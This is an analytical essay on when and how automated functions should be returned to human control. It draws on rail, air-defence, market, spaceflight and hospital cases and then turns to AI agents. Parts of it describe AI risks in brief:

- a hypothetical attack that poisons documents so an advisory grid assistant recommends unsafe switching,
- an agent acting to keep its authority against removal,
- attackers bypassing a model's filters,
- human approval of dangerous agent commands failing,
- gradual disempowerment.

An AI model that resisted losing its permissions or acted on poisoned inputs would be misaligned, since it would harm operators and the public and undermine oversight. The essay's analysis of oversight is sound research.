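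Stop-and-proceed mode has a similar problem. In March 2026 a driver entered it without permission before running a red signal near Huntington station, according to preliminary findings. A WMSC inspector checked seven uses of the mode over two days in June and found that one driver had not asked for permission.

Better driving by the computer would not remove either problem, because both arise after it has stopped receiving the information it needs. They are also a reason not to judge the safety of a hand-back by the safety of normal manual driving. A driver in manual mode usually still has automatic protection against a collision, but when that protection is off, the driver depends on a controller to remember every step of a rarely used procedure.

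### The Patriot's second look

The Patriot air defence system has a semi-automatic mode, in which it fires only if an operator approves, and an automatic mode, in which it fires unless an operator stops it. These correspond to levels 5 and 6 on the ten-level scale. *Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017) traces the automatic mode to Safeguard, an earlier American system for stopping nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Patriot works at lower altitudes, where it is much easier to mistake one object for another.

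Hawley, a psychologist with more than 35 years of experience with such systems, warned the US Army in 1992 against relying on Patriot's automatic mode. But the Army was very confident in Patriot after the 1991 Gulf War and went on to reduce its crews' training and experience.

During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, a Patriot unit mistook a British Tornado jet for a missile that homes in on radar. The rules allowed the crew to fire in self-defence, and they shot the jet down, killing both men on board.

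Commanders apparently then wanted people to take a second look before any launch. They had units put their launchers on standby, so that the system could not fire until someone made a launcher ready again. This was a partial reversion, but the units stayed in automatic mode, so it did not give people the decision to fire:

| Arrangement | What a person has to do before the system fires |
|---|---|
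| Semi-automatic | Approve the engagement |
| Automatic | Nothing |
| Automatic, with launchers on standby | Make a launcher ready, for whatever reason |

Soon afterwards, radar interference made the system report a ballistic missile that did not exist. The tactical director, the officer in charge at battalion level, ordered "Bring your launchers to ready", intending only to prepare. The system already had a target and was still in automatic mode, so the first available launcher fired. Near the end of its flight, the interceptor switched on its seeker to search for the reported missile. It detected a US Navy F-18 instead and destroyed it, killing the pilot.

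The standby arrangement failed because the command that made a launcher ready also removed the only thing stopping the machine from firing. According to Hawley, the director either did not know that the units were in automatic mode or forgot it under pressure. A safer design would have required a separate command to fire.

In Hawley's view, commanders could not switch everything to semi-automatic mode because ballistic missile engagements are too fast and complex for people to control directly. A second look by a person also added little information, because the director was responding to the same false missile track as the machine. It is therefore not clear that requiring a separate command would have saved the F-18.

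After the second shootdown, the Air Force, which controlled Patriot operations, barred the units from firing without specific permission for each engagement, even in self-defence. This returned the decision to people much more completely, but Hawley points out that there is often too little time to get permission before a ballistic missile hits. The restriction effectively took Patriot out of the war. No more ballistic missiles came, so nobody found out how much protection the restriction had removed. The Air Force still held the authority to fire when Hawley wrote in 2017.

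The Army changed less than seemed necessary after the accidents. It accepted that the system could be wrong, added oversight to firing decisions, taught crews how to question the system's target identifications, and included similar incidents in their training. But it did not lengthen the training much, and operators still moved to other jobs before they became fully proficient. In later tests of new Patriot software, the same kinds of incident still occurred, especially when crews faced situations they had not trained for.

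An Army board recommended a reprimand for the tactical director, arguing that there was enough evidence to abort the interceptor in flight. Hawley disagrees, because the crews had done what the Army trained them to do. If Hawley is right, punishing the director would not have helped prevent another accident, since the next crew would have had the same training and ambiguous command.

### One exchange slows down

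On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, American share prices collapsed and recovered within minutes, in what became known as the flash crash. The Dow Jones index fell by as much as 9.2% before closing 3.2% down. *Fragmentation of U.S. Equity Markets Worsened Plunge* (2010) describes how shares in large companies such as Accenture and Exelon briefly sold for pennies. There were too few buyers for the many automated sell orders.

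The New York Stock Exchange (NYSE) had a mechanism called liquidity replenishment points, which suspended automatic order matching in a share if its price moved too far too quickly. Trading in the share then slowed or paused so that people on the trading floor could help find buyers and new orders could come in. In effect, the exchange briefly handed order matching back to people.

No other exchange did this, though the same shares traded on all of them. Market rules generally stopped an exchange from ignoring a better price elsewhere, but only if a computer could accept that price immediately. Once the NYSE had slowed down, the other exchanges could ignore its prices. Orders went to exchanges with even fewer buyers, where some were matched with "stub quotes", token offers at absurd prices that nobody expects to use.

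According to Euromoney's *CFTC and SEC review the flash crash*, the CFTC and SEC (2010), which regulate futures and shares, suggested in their preliminary report that May that the NYSE's slowdown might have made matters worse because only the NYSE used it. In their final report in September, the regulators counted more than 20,000 trades, in over 300 securities, at prices at least 60% away from the securities' values moments earlier. The exchanges later cancelled these trades.

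The final report also describes a pause that seems to have worked. As the price of the main stock-index future plunged, a computer at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange halted trading in it for five seconds. Prices steadied when trading resumed and soon began to recover. This was a safe stop, since no person took over. The halt covered the whole market for the contract because nobody could trade the contract on another exchange.

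The difference suggests that one organisation may achieve little by handing work back to humans if the automated work can move elsewhere. Regulators drew a similar conclusion, and in June 2010 the SEC approved trading pauses for individual shares that applied on every exchange at once. However, the two markets differed in other ways, so the comparison does not prove that human involvement was the NYSE's mistake. The NYSE's mechanism might have worked well if every exchange had slowed down together.

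### A docking test on Mir

Uncrewed cargo ships normally docked with the Russian space station Mir using an automatic system called Kurs. Cosmonauts took over the docking even though Kurs had not failed. The system came from Ukraine and had become expensive after the Soviet Union broke up, so Russian officials wanted to know whether cosmonauts could dock the ships by remote control.

On 25 June 1997 Mir's commander, Vasily Tsibliyev, tried to manually dock a cargo ship that had undocked for the test. He steered it from inside the station, using hand controls and a television picture from a camera on the ship. The radar that normally measured distance and speed was off, so he had to judge both mainly from the station's size on his screen, where it was hard to see against the clouds below.

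The ship came in too fast and hit Spektr, one of the station's modules, puncturing its hull. Air began to escape. The crew pulled out the cables that ran through the hatch and sealed the module off, which saved the station but cut off much of its electricity. All three crew members survived. An earlier test in March had also failed, when the crew lost the television picture and the ship missed the station.

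Tsibliyev took over the steering without the measurements that the automatic system would have used. The collision is therefore weak evidence about whether a cosmonaut with a working radar display would have docked safely. But it shows that planners should not estimate a person's chance of error from manual work done with better instruments. Russian cargo ships continued to dock automatically, with remote control as a backup.

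The usual argument for reversion is that the machine has become too risky, but the test on Mir took place because the machine had become too expensive. Under the basic comparison described earlier, saving money on equipment does not make the person the safer choice.

### A sepsis alert in the pandemic

In April 2020, the University of Michigan's hospital switched off software that warned staff when a patient might be developing sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Doctors and researchers described the decision the following year in the *New England Journal of Medicine*. Many of the hospital's new patients had a fever because of Covid-19, so fever had become a poorer clue to bacterial sepsis, and the software was producing false alerts.

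In this case, people took back the function that had failed. The hospital only had to return the job of noticing which patients might need attention, because staff had always made the diagnosis and chosen the treatment. Doctors and nurses were also still in practice, because they had never stopped examining patients themselves.

The hospital may not have lost much by switching the alert off. A study of its pre-pandemic patients found that the software had missed about two thirds of sepsis cases, even though it had raised alerts for 18% of all patients. The decision was reasonable given what the hospital knew. But the published account of the shutdown does not compare how many cases staff missed before and after, so it is unknown whether the shutdown made patients safer.

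The case is most useful as an example of a trigger. The patients no longer resembled those the software was built for, though the software itself had not broken down or changed. Someone had to notice the change in patients, because a check for technical faults alone would have found none. The hospital had a committee responsible for such software and authorized to switch it off.

### Ford, and what selected cases can prove

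In 2026 Ford returned 350 engineers to quality work. It did so to improve quality rather than safety, so this is weaker evidence for a safety strategy than the other cases, but it shows that a company may want human expertise back for ordinary commercial reasons. Only later defect rates can show whether the change worked.

All these cases attracted attention because something went badly wrong or a prominent organisation changed course. Hand-backs that go smoothly don't lead to accident reports, so we can't use the share of failures among famous cases to estimate how often hand-backs fail in general.

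A single case can still disprove a general claim. The loss of the F-18 disproves the idea that a system is under human control whenever a person has to act before it fires. A case can also show a mechanism that designers can look for in other systems, such as a command with two effects or a person working without the machine's sensors.

A case cannot show what would have happened without the reversion. WMSC lists no fatal train collision on the Metro after 2009. Manual driving, the repairs to the track circuits and luck could explain this equally well. The Metro had only two fatal collisions in its first 33 years. At that rate, it had about a 40% chance of going another 15 years without one, even if manual driving made no difference.

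## Does the strategy work for AI agents and AI decision systems?

Returning functions to people can work for AI systems if someone can still do the work, if decisions come slowly enough for a person to consider each one, and if the organisation can remove the system's permissions without its cooperation. All three conditions are harder to meet with AI agents, which are programs that use a language model to carry out long tasks with tools such as a web browser or a command line.

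Reversion can take several forms. An agent can lose its permission to act and continue only as an adviser. For example, a coding agent that used to run commands on a company's servers might now propose them to an engineer, who runs them. An organisation can also return one class of decisions to staff, as when a bank lets software approve small loans but gives large ones back to loan officers. A developer can also restrict or withdraw a model that customers already use, so every customer has to find another way to do the work.

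An agent in advisory mode can still cause harm. *SoK* (Thapa, Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues, 2026), a survey of AI security in critical infrastructure, describes a hypothetical attack on an electricity grid. The attacker plants false information in documents that an AI assistant consults. The assistant then recommends an unsafe but plausible switching action, and an operator who is short of time accepts it. Taking away the assistant's permission to switch anything would not have helped, because it never had that permission, and the operator needed information from another source.

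### Restricting or withdrawing a model after release

The idea of restricting a model after its release comes from O'Brien, Ee and Williams (2023), in *Deployment corrections*, a report for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy. Testing before release cannot find every danger, they argue, partly because users later connect a model to new tools and find new ways to use it. They therefore want developers to prepare a range of restrictions in advance, as cybersecurity teams prepare for break-ins. Only some of these restrictions return work to people:

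| Correction | Example | Effect on the work |
|---|---|---|
| Restrict users | Block a group that has misused the model | Blocked users have to manage without it |
| Limit frequency | Cap the number of prompts per hour | The model does less of the work |
| Restrict capabilities | Let the model answer questions but not carry out tasks | People act on its advice |
| Restrict uses | Ban high-stakes applications | People or other software take over those applications |
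| Shut down | Withdraw the model from the market | People or other software take over everything |

The process has four stages. The developer first prepares by setting triggers, deciding who has the authority to act on them, and arranging fallbacks with customers. It then monitors the model, applies a correction when a trigger occurs, and repairs the model and restores service. In one hypothetical scenario, a company withdraws its best model because attackers have learned to bypass its filters. Customers whose work affects safety get priority in switching to less capable systems, human operators or both.

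A developer can withdraw a model within minutes, but its customers have to supply the people who take over the model's work. The customers don't choose when this happens, and they may all need extra staff at once. O'Brien and colleagues recommend that contracts warn customers about possible corrections, but a warning is only useful to customers that keep enough trained staff.

Withdrawal also becomes harder as customers come to depend on a model. Microsoft shut down its chatbot Tay after 16 hours, and Meta withdrew its science model Galactica after three days, before many other products relied on either. A developer that withdraws a widely used model may break its customers' products and lose those customers to a less cautious competitor. The framework also does not cover models that anyone can download, because the developer can no longer control access to them.

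*Adapting cybersecurity frameworks to manage frontier AI risks* (2024) repeated the recommendation and added that corrections need continuous logging and agreed thresholds. Developers have since used some of these measures. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, because it had made the model excessively flattering. OpenAI restored the previous version, so the work went to an older model rather than to a person. Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, does return decisions to people. In its automatic mode, a second AI system checks the agent's actions and blocks dangerous ones. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, the user has to approve actions by hand.

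### Approval by habit

Giving people the final decision does little good if they approve whatever they are shown. Amazon's cloud computing business, AWS, warned in its 2026 statement *Four security principles for agentic AI systems* that if every action needs approval, approval becomes "reflexive rather than deliberate", and the liability shifts to reviewers who never had a fair chance of doing the job well. Eric Brandwine, a vice president at Amazon Security, said reviewers start well but "pretty quickly they'll be doing a poor job", according to Hembree's *Why Amazon Says Human-in-the-Loop AI Oversight Is Failing* (2026). Hembree adds that Amazon sells AI agents and would benefit if customers stopped checking each action.

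The most detailed data are in Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Users approved 97% of the agent's requests for permission. Most requests were probably harmless, so that figure alone does not show carelessness. Anthropic therefore paid 1,053 professional testers to do coding work with the agent, and once in each session replaced the text of a request with a clearly dangerous command. It also ran the same commands past its classifier. The published totals give this breakdown:

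| | Classifier blocked it | Classifier allowed it |
|---|---|---|
| **Tester blocked it** | 137 | 6 |
| **Tester approved it** | 800 | 110 |

The testers caught 13.6% of the dangerous commands and the classifier caught 89%. Requiring both to approve would have stopped 943 commands, compared with 937 for the classifier alone, so human approval would have added almost nothing. Testers also became less attentive during a session, blocking about 17% of the dangerous commands early on but about 5% after 50 or more requests.

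The testers had less reason to be careful than a developer whose own files are at risk, so real users may do better. Anthropic also has a commercial interest in longer autonomous sessions. Its data from real use support the same conclusion. Among sessions flagged by its safety systems, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a serious harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in automatic mode. This evidence is weaker because users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work.

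Users also remove approval steps. A quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start with permission checks switched off. An earlier Anthropic study, reported by The Decoder in February 2026, found that new users let the agent run without any approvals in about 20% of sessions, while users with around 750 sessions of experience did so in more than 40%. The experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of work steps compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic interprets this as a shift from approving each step to stepping in when something goes wrong. On the ten-level scale, these users had moved the agent from level 5 back to level 6 or higher, and a company that had returned the decision to them as a safety measure would have lost that protection.

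The best approach is to return fewer decisions to people and give them time to make each one. If an agent proposes 1,000 actions a day, a reviewer who spends 30 seconds on each needs more than eight hours to check them all. If only 20 of those actions could do serious harm, the reviewer could spend ten minutes on each and finish in under three and a half hours. AWS recommends selecting actions for a person to decide on, such as financial transactions or changes to valuable data. It also recommends recording what the agent proposed, what the person decided and what happened, so that the organisation can extend or withdraw the agent's autonomy for one type of action at a time.

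Claude Code users seem to think harder about larger decisions. They reject 39% of the agent's plans, compared with 3% of its requests for a single action. This does not prove that they review plans well, since plans may need changing more often. But it shows that the same users who approve nearly every command will reject plans. Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to working systems.

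### Work that no person has done

People may be unable to take over work that an AI system has done from the beginning. Suppose AI agents write an 800,000-line program for a company in a few months, while one engineer directs them. Nobody at the company wrote the code, and most of the staff have never read it.

Anyone who took over that program without AI would first have to understand it. At an assumed pace of 200 lines an hour, reading its 800,000 lines would take 4,000 hours, or about two working years. Ten engineers could divide the code and finish in ten weeks, but each would know only a tenth of it. If agents rewrote 5% of the code every month, reading the changes would take another 200 hours a month, more than one full-time job.

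This obstacle is less serious than it looks, because a finished program keeps running when the agents stop changing it. People have to take over its maintenance, but much of that can wait. The company's engineers could also take over one component at a time, starting with the one that needs attention. Urgent problems are harder to handle, such as a security flaw that attackers are already exploiting. The engineers might then have only a few hours to fix it, and someone who has never read the affected code could easily make things worse.

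A company can reduce this risk while the agents are still working. It could require that at least two engineers understand each critical component well enough to repair it unaided, and test them by planting a fault. It could also keep the old program ready to run, although it becomes less useful as customers come to rely on features that only the new one has. Both precautions use up some of the time that AI saved. If the company takes neither, its real fallback is another AI system or a safe stop.

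### When the machine is better at the job

Anthropic's testers approved most of the dangerous commands that the classifier blocked, so they were not a reasonable substitute for it. The usual argument for reversion assumes that a person would be.

The same problem could arise in medicine. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a hospital's AI system correctly diagnoses 80% of very hard cases and its generalist physicians 40%. By the basic comparison described earlier, the hospital should return these diagnoses to the physicians only if the AI's error rate rose from 20% to more than 60%, even if the changeover never failed. If the hospital switched off a working system as a precaution, it would get 400 fewer correct diagnoses in every 1,000 such cases.

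Defenders of reversion can reply that such figures describe a working system on one set of cases. They are no longer a guide once the system develops an unexplained fault, attackers tamper with it, or the patients change, as they did at the University of Michigan's hospital in 2020. A faulty system might be wrong about nearly everyone with a particular disease. The percentages also count all errors equally, so a hospital would need to know whether the AI's mistakes were more dangerous than the physicians'. The hospital could also call in specialists, who may do better than generalists on very hard cases.

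The reply justifies keeping physicians able to diagnose without AI, but not returning diagnosis to them whenever the AI looks risky. If the AI is this much better, a hospital should first consider an earlier version of the system or a second one from another developer, with physicians checking the results against the patient in front of them, and should have physicians work alone only as a last resort. Advisory mode is a compromise with its own risk, since a language model's wrong recommendations made physicians less accurate in the trial described earlier.

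There are reasons other than accuracy to keep a decision with a person. A court might want a judge to pass sentence even if software predicted reoffending better, because the defendant is entitled to an explanation from someone accountable for the decision. Legitimacy of this kind can justify permanently reserving a decision for people, but doing so does not make the decisions safer.

### Removing authority without the agent's consent

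An agent might act to keep its authority if losing it would make its goal harder to reach, so reversion must not depend on the agent's consent. The organisation should be able to cancel the agent's passwords and access to tools from outside. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) points out that a capable system need not resist intervention. Outside control is useful even without resistance, because an agent that has crashed or misunderstood its instructions may not hand over properly either. Staff also need a log of unfinished work that the agent cannot edit, so that they know what they are taking over.

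### What European law requires

The European Union's AI Act regulates human oversight of "high-risk" AI systems, such as those used in hiring, education and access to essential services. The current text of Article 14, on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, requires developers to design these systems so that people can oversee them during use. Overseers must be able to understand a system's limits, interpret its output, override it and stop it safely. They must also be able to stay alert to automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's advice when it is wrong. Sharma and Pursiainen note that the required measures include, where relevant, built-in limits that the system cannot override. This fits the principle that reversion should not need the agent's consent.

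A stricter rule applies to biometric identification, such as matching a face to a database. According to the text reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. The rule does not apply to policing, migration, border control or asylum where EU or national law considers it disproportionate.

Article 26 requires organisations that use these systems to assign oversight to people with "the necessary competence, training and authority" (European Commission, *Article 26*) and to give them the support they need. If using the system may endanger health, safety or fundamental rights, the organisation must suspend its use and inform the provider and the authorities, as the law firm Taylor Wessing explains. This duty to suspend use is the closest the Act comes to requiring a return to human control.

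Neither article applies yet. Both were due to take effect on 2 August 2026, but an amending law came into force on 27 July, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. The obligations now start on 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and on 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as machinery, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*.

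The articles leave open whether an overseer must be able to do the work without the AI. A bank could train a loan officer to read the software's scores, recognise odd results and press the stop button. The officer might count as competent to oversee the software without ever having assessed an application unaided. If the bank then had to suspend the software, it could do so safely but would have nobody to process the loans. The AI Act does not require a specific amount of practice, as the American rules for reactor operators described earlier do, and it sets no minimum number of staff.

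The legal scholars Crootof, Kaminski and Price (2023) criticise this way of regulating in *Humans in the Loop*. They argue that lawmakers fall into a "MABA-MABA trap" when they respond to an algorithm's weaknesses by adding a person without considering how the two will work together. The name comes from lists of what "men are better at" and "machines are better at", like the one Fitts drew up in 1951. The AI Act partly avoids the trap by requiring training, authority and awareness of automation bias. Regulators could do more to avoid it before December 2027 by stating that "competence" includes being able to do the work during a suspension, at least where the work cannot wait.

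### Scoring which jobs stay human

Some organisations want to decide which jobs to keep human before they automate anything. The Santander AI Lab's protocol of July 2026, by Rodríguez Arias and colleagues, scores each job from 0 to 1 on four kinds of risk. The job has to pass five tests, or gates, in order, followed by a check on the combined score:

| Test | Passes if | Result if it fails |
|---|---|---|
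| Net benefit | Automation saves at least 15% | A person keeps the job |
| Loss of unwritten knowledge | Risk is below 0.70 | A person keeps the job |
| Loss of resilience | Risk is below 0.70 | A person keeps the job |
| Exposure to regulation | Risk is below 0.70 | AI does the job and a person supervises |
| Loss of trust | Risk is below 0.70 | AI assists and a person decides |
| Combined score | Weighted average is below 0.60 | AI does the job and a person supervises |

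The combined score has a lower threshold so that it catches jobs with several moderate risks. A job that scored 0.65 on all four would pass every gate but fail this check.

One of the protocol's examples is incident triage, the job of deciding what to do first when a company's computer systems break down. Automation would halve its cost, and the knowledge it needs is mostly written down, so it passes the first two gates. It fails the third with a resilience risk of 0.82. That score has three parts:

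$$0.35 \times 0.985 + 0.35 \times 0.50 + 0.30 \times 1.00 \approx 0.82$$

The first part, which measures how hard it would be to recover from a failure, is close to the maximum because there is no manual fallback and the company can tolerate only an hour of downtime. The last part is at the maximum because five other automated systems depend on the job. The middle part, which concerns unfamiliar threats, must be about 0.50 to produce the published total. The protocol therefore leaves incident triage with a person.

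The weights come from internal expert consensus at the Santander AI Lab, not from data on what happened after jobs were automated. Different weights can change the result. For example, if the middle part had a weight of 0.60 and the others 0.20 each, incident triage would score just under 0.70 and pass the gate. A study comparing the protocol with past decisions is under way but has no results yet. Two analysts might also score the same job differently, because some inputs are personal judgements on a scale of 1 to 5.

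One input seems to be scored in the wrong direction. A job scores as less risky to automate if the person doing it detects new kinds of threat, although losing the person would do the most damage in that case. Answering "yes" instead of "no" for this input lowers the resilience score by about 0.17, more than the 0.12 by which incident triage exceeds the threshold.

The protocol is meant for deciding whether to automate jobs, but it could also prompt a company to return a job to people, because the company has to reassess every automated job each quarter. That reassessment may come too late. Suppose a job has a resilience risk of 0.65 when the company automates it, with a manual backup in place. If the backup later disappears, the score rises by 0.10 to 0.75, and under the protocol the job should then go to a person, but nobody is left who can do it. The company would do better to treat the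 loss of the backup itself as a trigger, while the people who know the job are still there.

### Dependence and gradual disempowerment

A series of sensible decisions can leave an organisation unable to work without AI. Rodríguez Arias and colleagues call this "automation debt", and their protocol issues a warning when automated steps make up at least 80% of the working time in a process. In their example, a bank triggers the warning by automating all five equally long steps of its lending process. If regulations require a person to supervise the AI at one step, the automated share falls to 80%, which still meets the threshold, but the legal requirement cancels the warning. The bank could be just as dependent as before, because the person who supervises one step may not know how to perform the other four.

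The same process could affect a whole society. Sienicki and Sienicki describe how people might transfer more and more important decisions to AI, lose meaningful influence over them, and finally lose any realistic way to regain it. They call this last stage permanent disempowerment. It would not require a disaster or a hostile machine, and people could remain alive and prosperous throughout. People can delegate decisions without reaching this stage if they keep the right to decide, alternatives to the AI, and institutions that can change the arrangement.

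Sienicki and Sienicki describe what could happen but do not estimate how likely it is. Their analysis is useful here because it separates the right to take a function back from the ability to do so. A government might keep full legal authority over an AI system that assesses benefit claims, yet have no staff who could assess them and no other supplier. It could then only accept the system's decisions or pay no benefits.

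Reversion can avoid this without restoring the old way of working. If a government kept enough caseworkers to handle urgent claims, held its records in a form that another system can read, and had a second supplier ready for the rest, it could withdraw the first system without stopping payments to the people who most need them. A plant can test such arrangements by running for 72 hours without AI. Where many organisations use the same few models to provide a service, regulators would have to test several organisations at once, because each one's plan may rely on borrowing staff or capacity from the others.

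## Is it a reason to deploy autonomous systems more slowly?

The option of returning functions to people is a reason to deploy sooner if taking them back would be easy, and a reason to deploy more slowly only if it would be difficult or come too late. Reversion is separate from slower deployment because it withdraws a function that a machine already performs, while slower deployment delays the next one. A hospital that has doctors read scans for another year while it tests new software is deploying slowly rather than reverting.

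Some people see reversion as a substitute for delay, since an organisation that can easily take a function back can deploy the machine and correct its mistakes later. Others think it is better to wait, because skills and alternatives disappear once a machine takes over. Some human factors researchers derive both reversion and delay from one principle, that a machine should do a whole task or leave it to people.

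### The cost of taking a function back

A two-year example with invented numbers shows what the disagreement depends on. A system yields benefits of 10 a year, but there is a 20% chance that it also causes harm of 40 a year. Reversing the deployment costs $c$. The organisation can deploy now and reverse after a year if the system proves harmful, or spend the first year on trials that show for certain whether it is harmful.

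| Choice | First year | Second year | Expected total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deploy now | 10 − 0.2 × 40 = 2 | 0.8 × 10 − 0.2$c$ | 10 − 0.2$c$ |
| Wait for trials | 0 | 0.8 × 10 = 8 | 8 |

Deploying first is better only if $c$ is below 10, which is one year's benefit. People who disagree about whether to deploy and correct or to wait are in effect making different assumptions about the size of $c$.

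The cost of reversal includes retraining staff whose skills have faded, so it probably rises the longer the machine runs. An organisation can lower this cost by keeping a manual reserve. Suppose a reserve cuts it from 20 to 5, which raises the value of deploying first from 6 to 9, before the cost of the reserve itself. If waiting is worth 8, deploying first is better as long as the reserve costs less than 1. An organisation that will not pay for a reserve should wait.

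### When only use reveals the harm

Waiting a year helps only if the organisation learns something in that year. Suppose trials reveal nothing, because the harm appears only when many people use the system. After waiting, the organisation would face the same gamble in the second year, worth 10 − 8 = 2 on average. Deploying immediately would then be better even if the organisation could never reverse the deployment, because two years of use would be worth 4 on average.

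Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, builds an economic model around this point. If reversal is free and full use reveals any harm within the first period, adopting at once is worthwhile when

$$b - \mu d + w(1-\mu)b > 0$$

Here $b$ is the benefit per period, $d$ is the harm per period if the system is harmful, $\mu$ is the chance that it is, and $w$ is the weight given to the second period. With the numbers above and $w = 1$, the left side is 10, the same as in the table when $c$ is zero. If the harm were 60 instead of 40, the system would lose 2 on average in its first year, but the total over both years would still be 6. Deployment can therefore be worthwhile because of what people learn from it, even when the first year brings a loss on average.

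Gans also considers adoption that nobody can reverse. In that version, the chance of detecting a harm equals the share of possible uses that adopt the system in the first period. Applied to the example, the model gives these totals:

| Share adopted in the first year | Expected total |
|---|---|
| None | 2.00 |
| Two thirds | 4.67 |
| All | 4.00 |

Partial adoption comes out best because it reveals most of what full adoption would and leaves fewer users stuck with a harmful system. In a 2024 article for Project Syndicate, Gans therefore calls the choice between AI and no AI a "false dilemma" and recommends small experiments and ways to make adoption more reversible.

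Small experiments work less well for harms that develop slowly. The same article mentions the concern that social media damages children's mental health, for which there is no simple regulatory fix now that the platforms are everywhere. If a harm takes ten years to show, a one-year experiment would miss it, and reversal would become harder over those ten years.

### Slow adoption when some users cannot switch back

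Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, give a more cautious answer. In their model, a new technology spreads through the economy and may turn out to have disastrous uses. If it does, some sectors can return to the old technology and some cannot. They suggest that schools might be unable to give up chatbots even after it became clear that chatbots harmed learning.

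A sector should adopt the new technology when

$$\alpha Q_N - Q_O > \mu\lambda\eta\left[\frac{Q_O}{\rho - g_O} + \frac{(\delta-\alpha)Q_N}{\rho - g_N}\right]$$

The left side is the extra output from switching now, where $Q_N$ and $Q_O$ are the quality of the new and old technologies and $\alpha$ is how well the new one suits the sector. The right side is the expected loss from being trapped with the new technology, where $\mu$ is the chance that a disaster ever comes, $\lambda$ is its arrival rate, and $\eta$ is the chance that the sector cannot switch back. The bracket adds the old technology's lost output to the new technology's damage in excess of its own output. In the bracket, $\delta$ sets the size of the damage, $g_O$ and $g_N$ are the growth rates of the old and new technologies, and $\rho$ is society's discount rate.

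As years pass without a disaster, $\mu$ falls and more sectors should adopt the new technology. In Acemoglu and Lensman's example, the initial chance of a disaster is 20%, the damage is one to five times a sector's output, and there is a 50% chance that a sector cannot switch back. Full adoption takes about 40 years if the new technology grows by 2.6% a year, and almost 60 years if it grows by 3.8%.

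When the damage from misuse is large, faster growth delays adoption. A more capable technology does more damage when people misuse it, and a short delay matters little when most of the benefits lie far in the future. If the damage is small compared with the technology's output, faster growth speeds up adoption instead.

Reversion enters the model through $\eta$. If every sector could switch back, the right side would be zero, and each sector should adopt as soon as the new technology produced more than the old one. Smaller improvements matter too, as the same formula shows:

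| Growth of the new technology | Full adoption if half of sectors cannot switch back | If a tenth cannot |
|---|---|---|
| 2.6% a year | 43 years | 22 years |
| 3.8% a year | 59 years | 34 years |

On these assumptions, keeping people able to take functions back would roughly halve the wait. The exact number of years means little, because Acemoglu and Lensman chose most of the inputs for illustration and stress how uncertain they are. They also assume that society learns about the danger at the same rate whether or not anyone uses the technology. They concede that early adoption in a few sectors might speed up learning, but leave the question to later work. Gans's main criticism is that the case for delay results from this assumption about learning.

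### The cliff-edge principle

In *The "Problem" of Automation*, the human factors researcher Norman (1989) argues that automation causes trouble at an intermediate level, when it can take over from people but cannot handle every abnormality, and that designers should make it "less intelligent or more so". He cites a 1985 incident in which an engine on a China Airlines 747 slowly lost power. The autopilot compensated without alerting the crew until it could do no more, and the aircraft rolled and fell 31,500 feet before the pilots recovered it.

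Young and Stanton (2023), in *To automate or not to automate*, summarise this advice as improving automation or removing it, and develop it into the cliff-edge principle. Their argument has four premises:

1. Automation usually takes over part of a task and leaves people the rest, including the job of stepping in when the machine cannot cope.
2. People do that job badly, because their attention drifts and they get out of practice.
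3. People rely more on a machine that rarely fails, so they are least prepared when automation is almost complete.
4. These problems disappear only when the machine can do the whole task in every situation without oversight.

They conclude that people should stay in active control until designers can go straight to full automation. Until then, designers should use the same technology to inform people instead of replacing them. For example, a car's display could use sensor data to show how quickly the gap to the car in front is closing, and leave the braking to the driver.

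The claim that people are bad at standing by to take over from automation fits the results for Anthropic's testers, who blocked a smaller share of dangerous commands later in a session, and for the 747 pilots, who struggled to navigate without the flight computer. The claim that intermediate automation is the worst stage is less secure, because better automation also needs people less often. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a basic system needs its driver on one trip in 100, and the driver fails to take over 5% of the time. That makes five failed takeovers in 10,000 trips. If a better system needs its driver on one trip in 1,000 but the driver fails half the time, the rate is the same. If the system needs the driver on only one trip in 10,000, and the driver still fails half the time, the rate drops to one failed takeover in 20,000 trips, a tenth of the basic system's rate.

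The principle also has exceptions. Young and Stanton accept automation of small parts of a task that need little conscious thought or exceed human ability, such as stability control in cars. Norman only partly supports the principle, because the 1989 paper attributes problems more to a lack of feedback than to the amount of automation. A human co-pilot who had to correct the 747 more and more would probably have said so. In a 2014 keynote, *The Human Side of Automation*, Norman suggested that drivers should choose the route and speed while the car handles precise steering and braking. Young and Stanton would rather avoid this kind of deliberately intermediate automation.

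The cliff-edge principle means delaying a new system, and it suggests returning a function to human control if a system already in use can do only part of a consciously controlled task. But it also counts against any design that hands control back during operation, because such designs need a person on standby, and the principle rests on doubts about relying on one. A company could therefore accept the principle, return a function to its staff permanently, and reject a machine that hands over control when it can't cope.

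### Lives lost by waiting

Delay has victims too if the machine is already safer than people. Kalra and Groves (2017), in *The Enemy of Good*, a report for the research organisation RAND, modelled American road deaths under different policies on driverless cars. RAND's *Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives* (2017) compares two of their 500 scenarios:

| | Early release | Late release |
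|---|---|---|
| Cars go on sale | 2020 | 2040 |
| Safety at release | 10% safer than the average driver | Nearly perfect |
| Share of miles reaches 80% | 2060 | 2070 |
| Lives saved by 2070 | 1.1 million | 580,000 |

Early release saved more lives in the long run in every scenario. This example, like Gans's, includes an assumption about learning from use. Here, the cars improve quickly once they are on the road and become about 90% safer than people by 2035. Kalra added that a public backlash after a crash could stop the whole industry, and that the right time to release the cars is probably when they are somewhere between slightly better than average and nearly perfect. RAND discloses that Kalra's husband ran a company developing such vehicles, and says that neither he nor the company influenced the report.

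Young and Stanton answer that such estimates may leave out the harm that automation does to human performance, and that driver support could improve safety without taking control away from the driver. The first point applies to cars that need a driver as a fallback, but it matters little for driverless cars, which do not depend on a driver's attention. To support the second point, they would need to estimate how many deaths driver support could prevent, and they do not.

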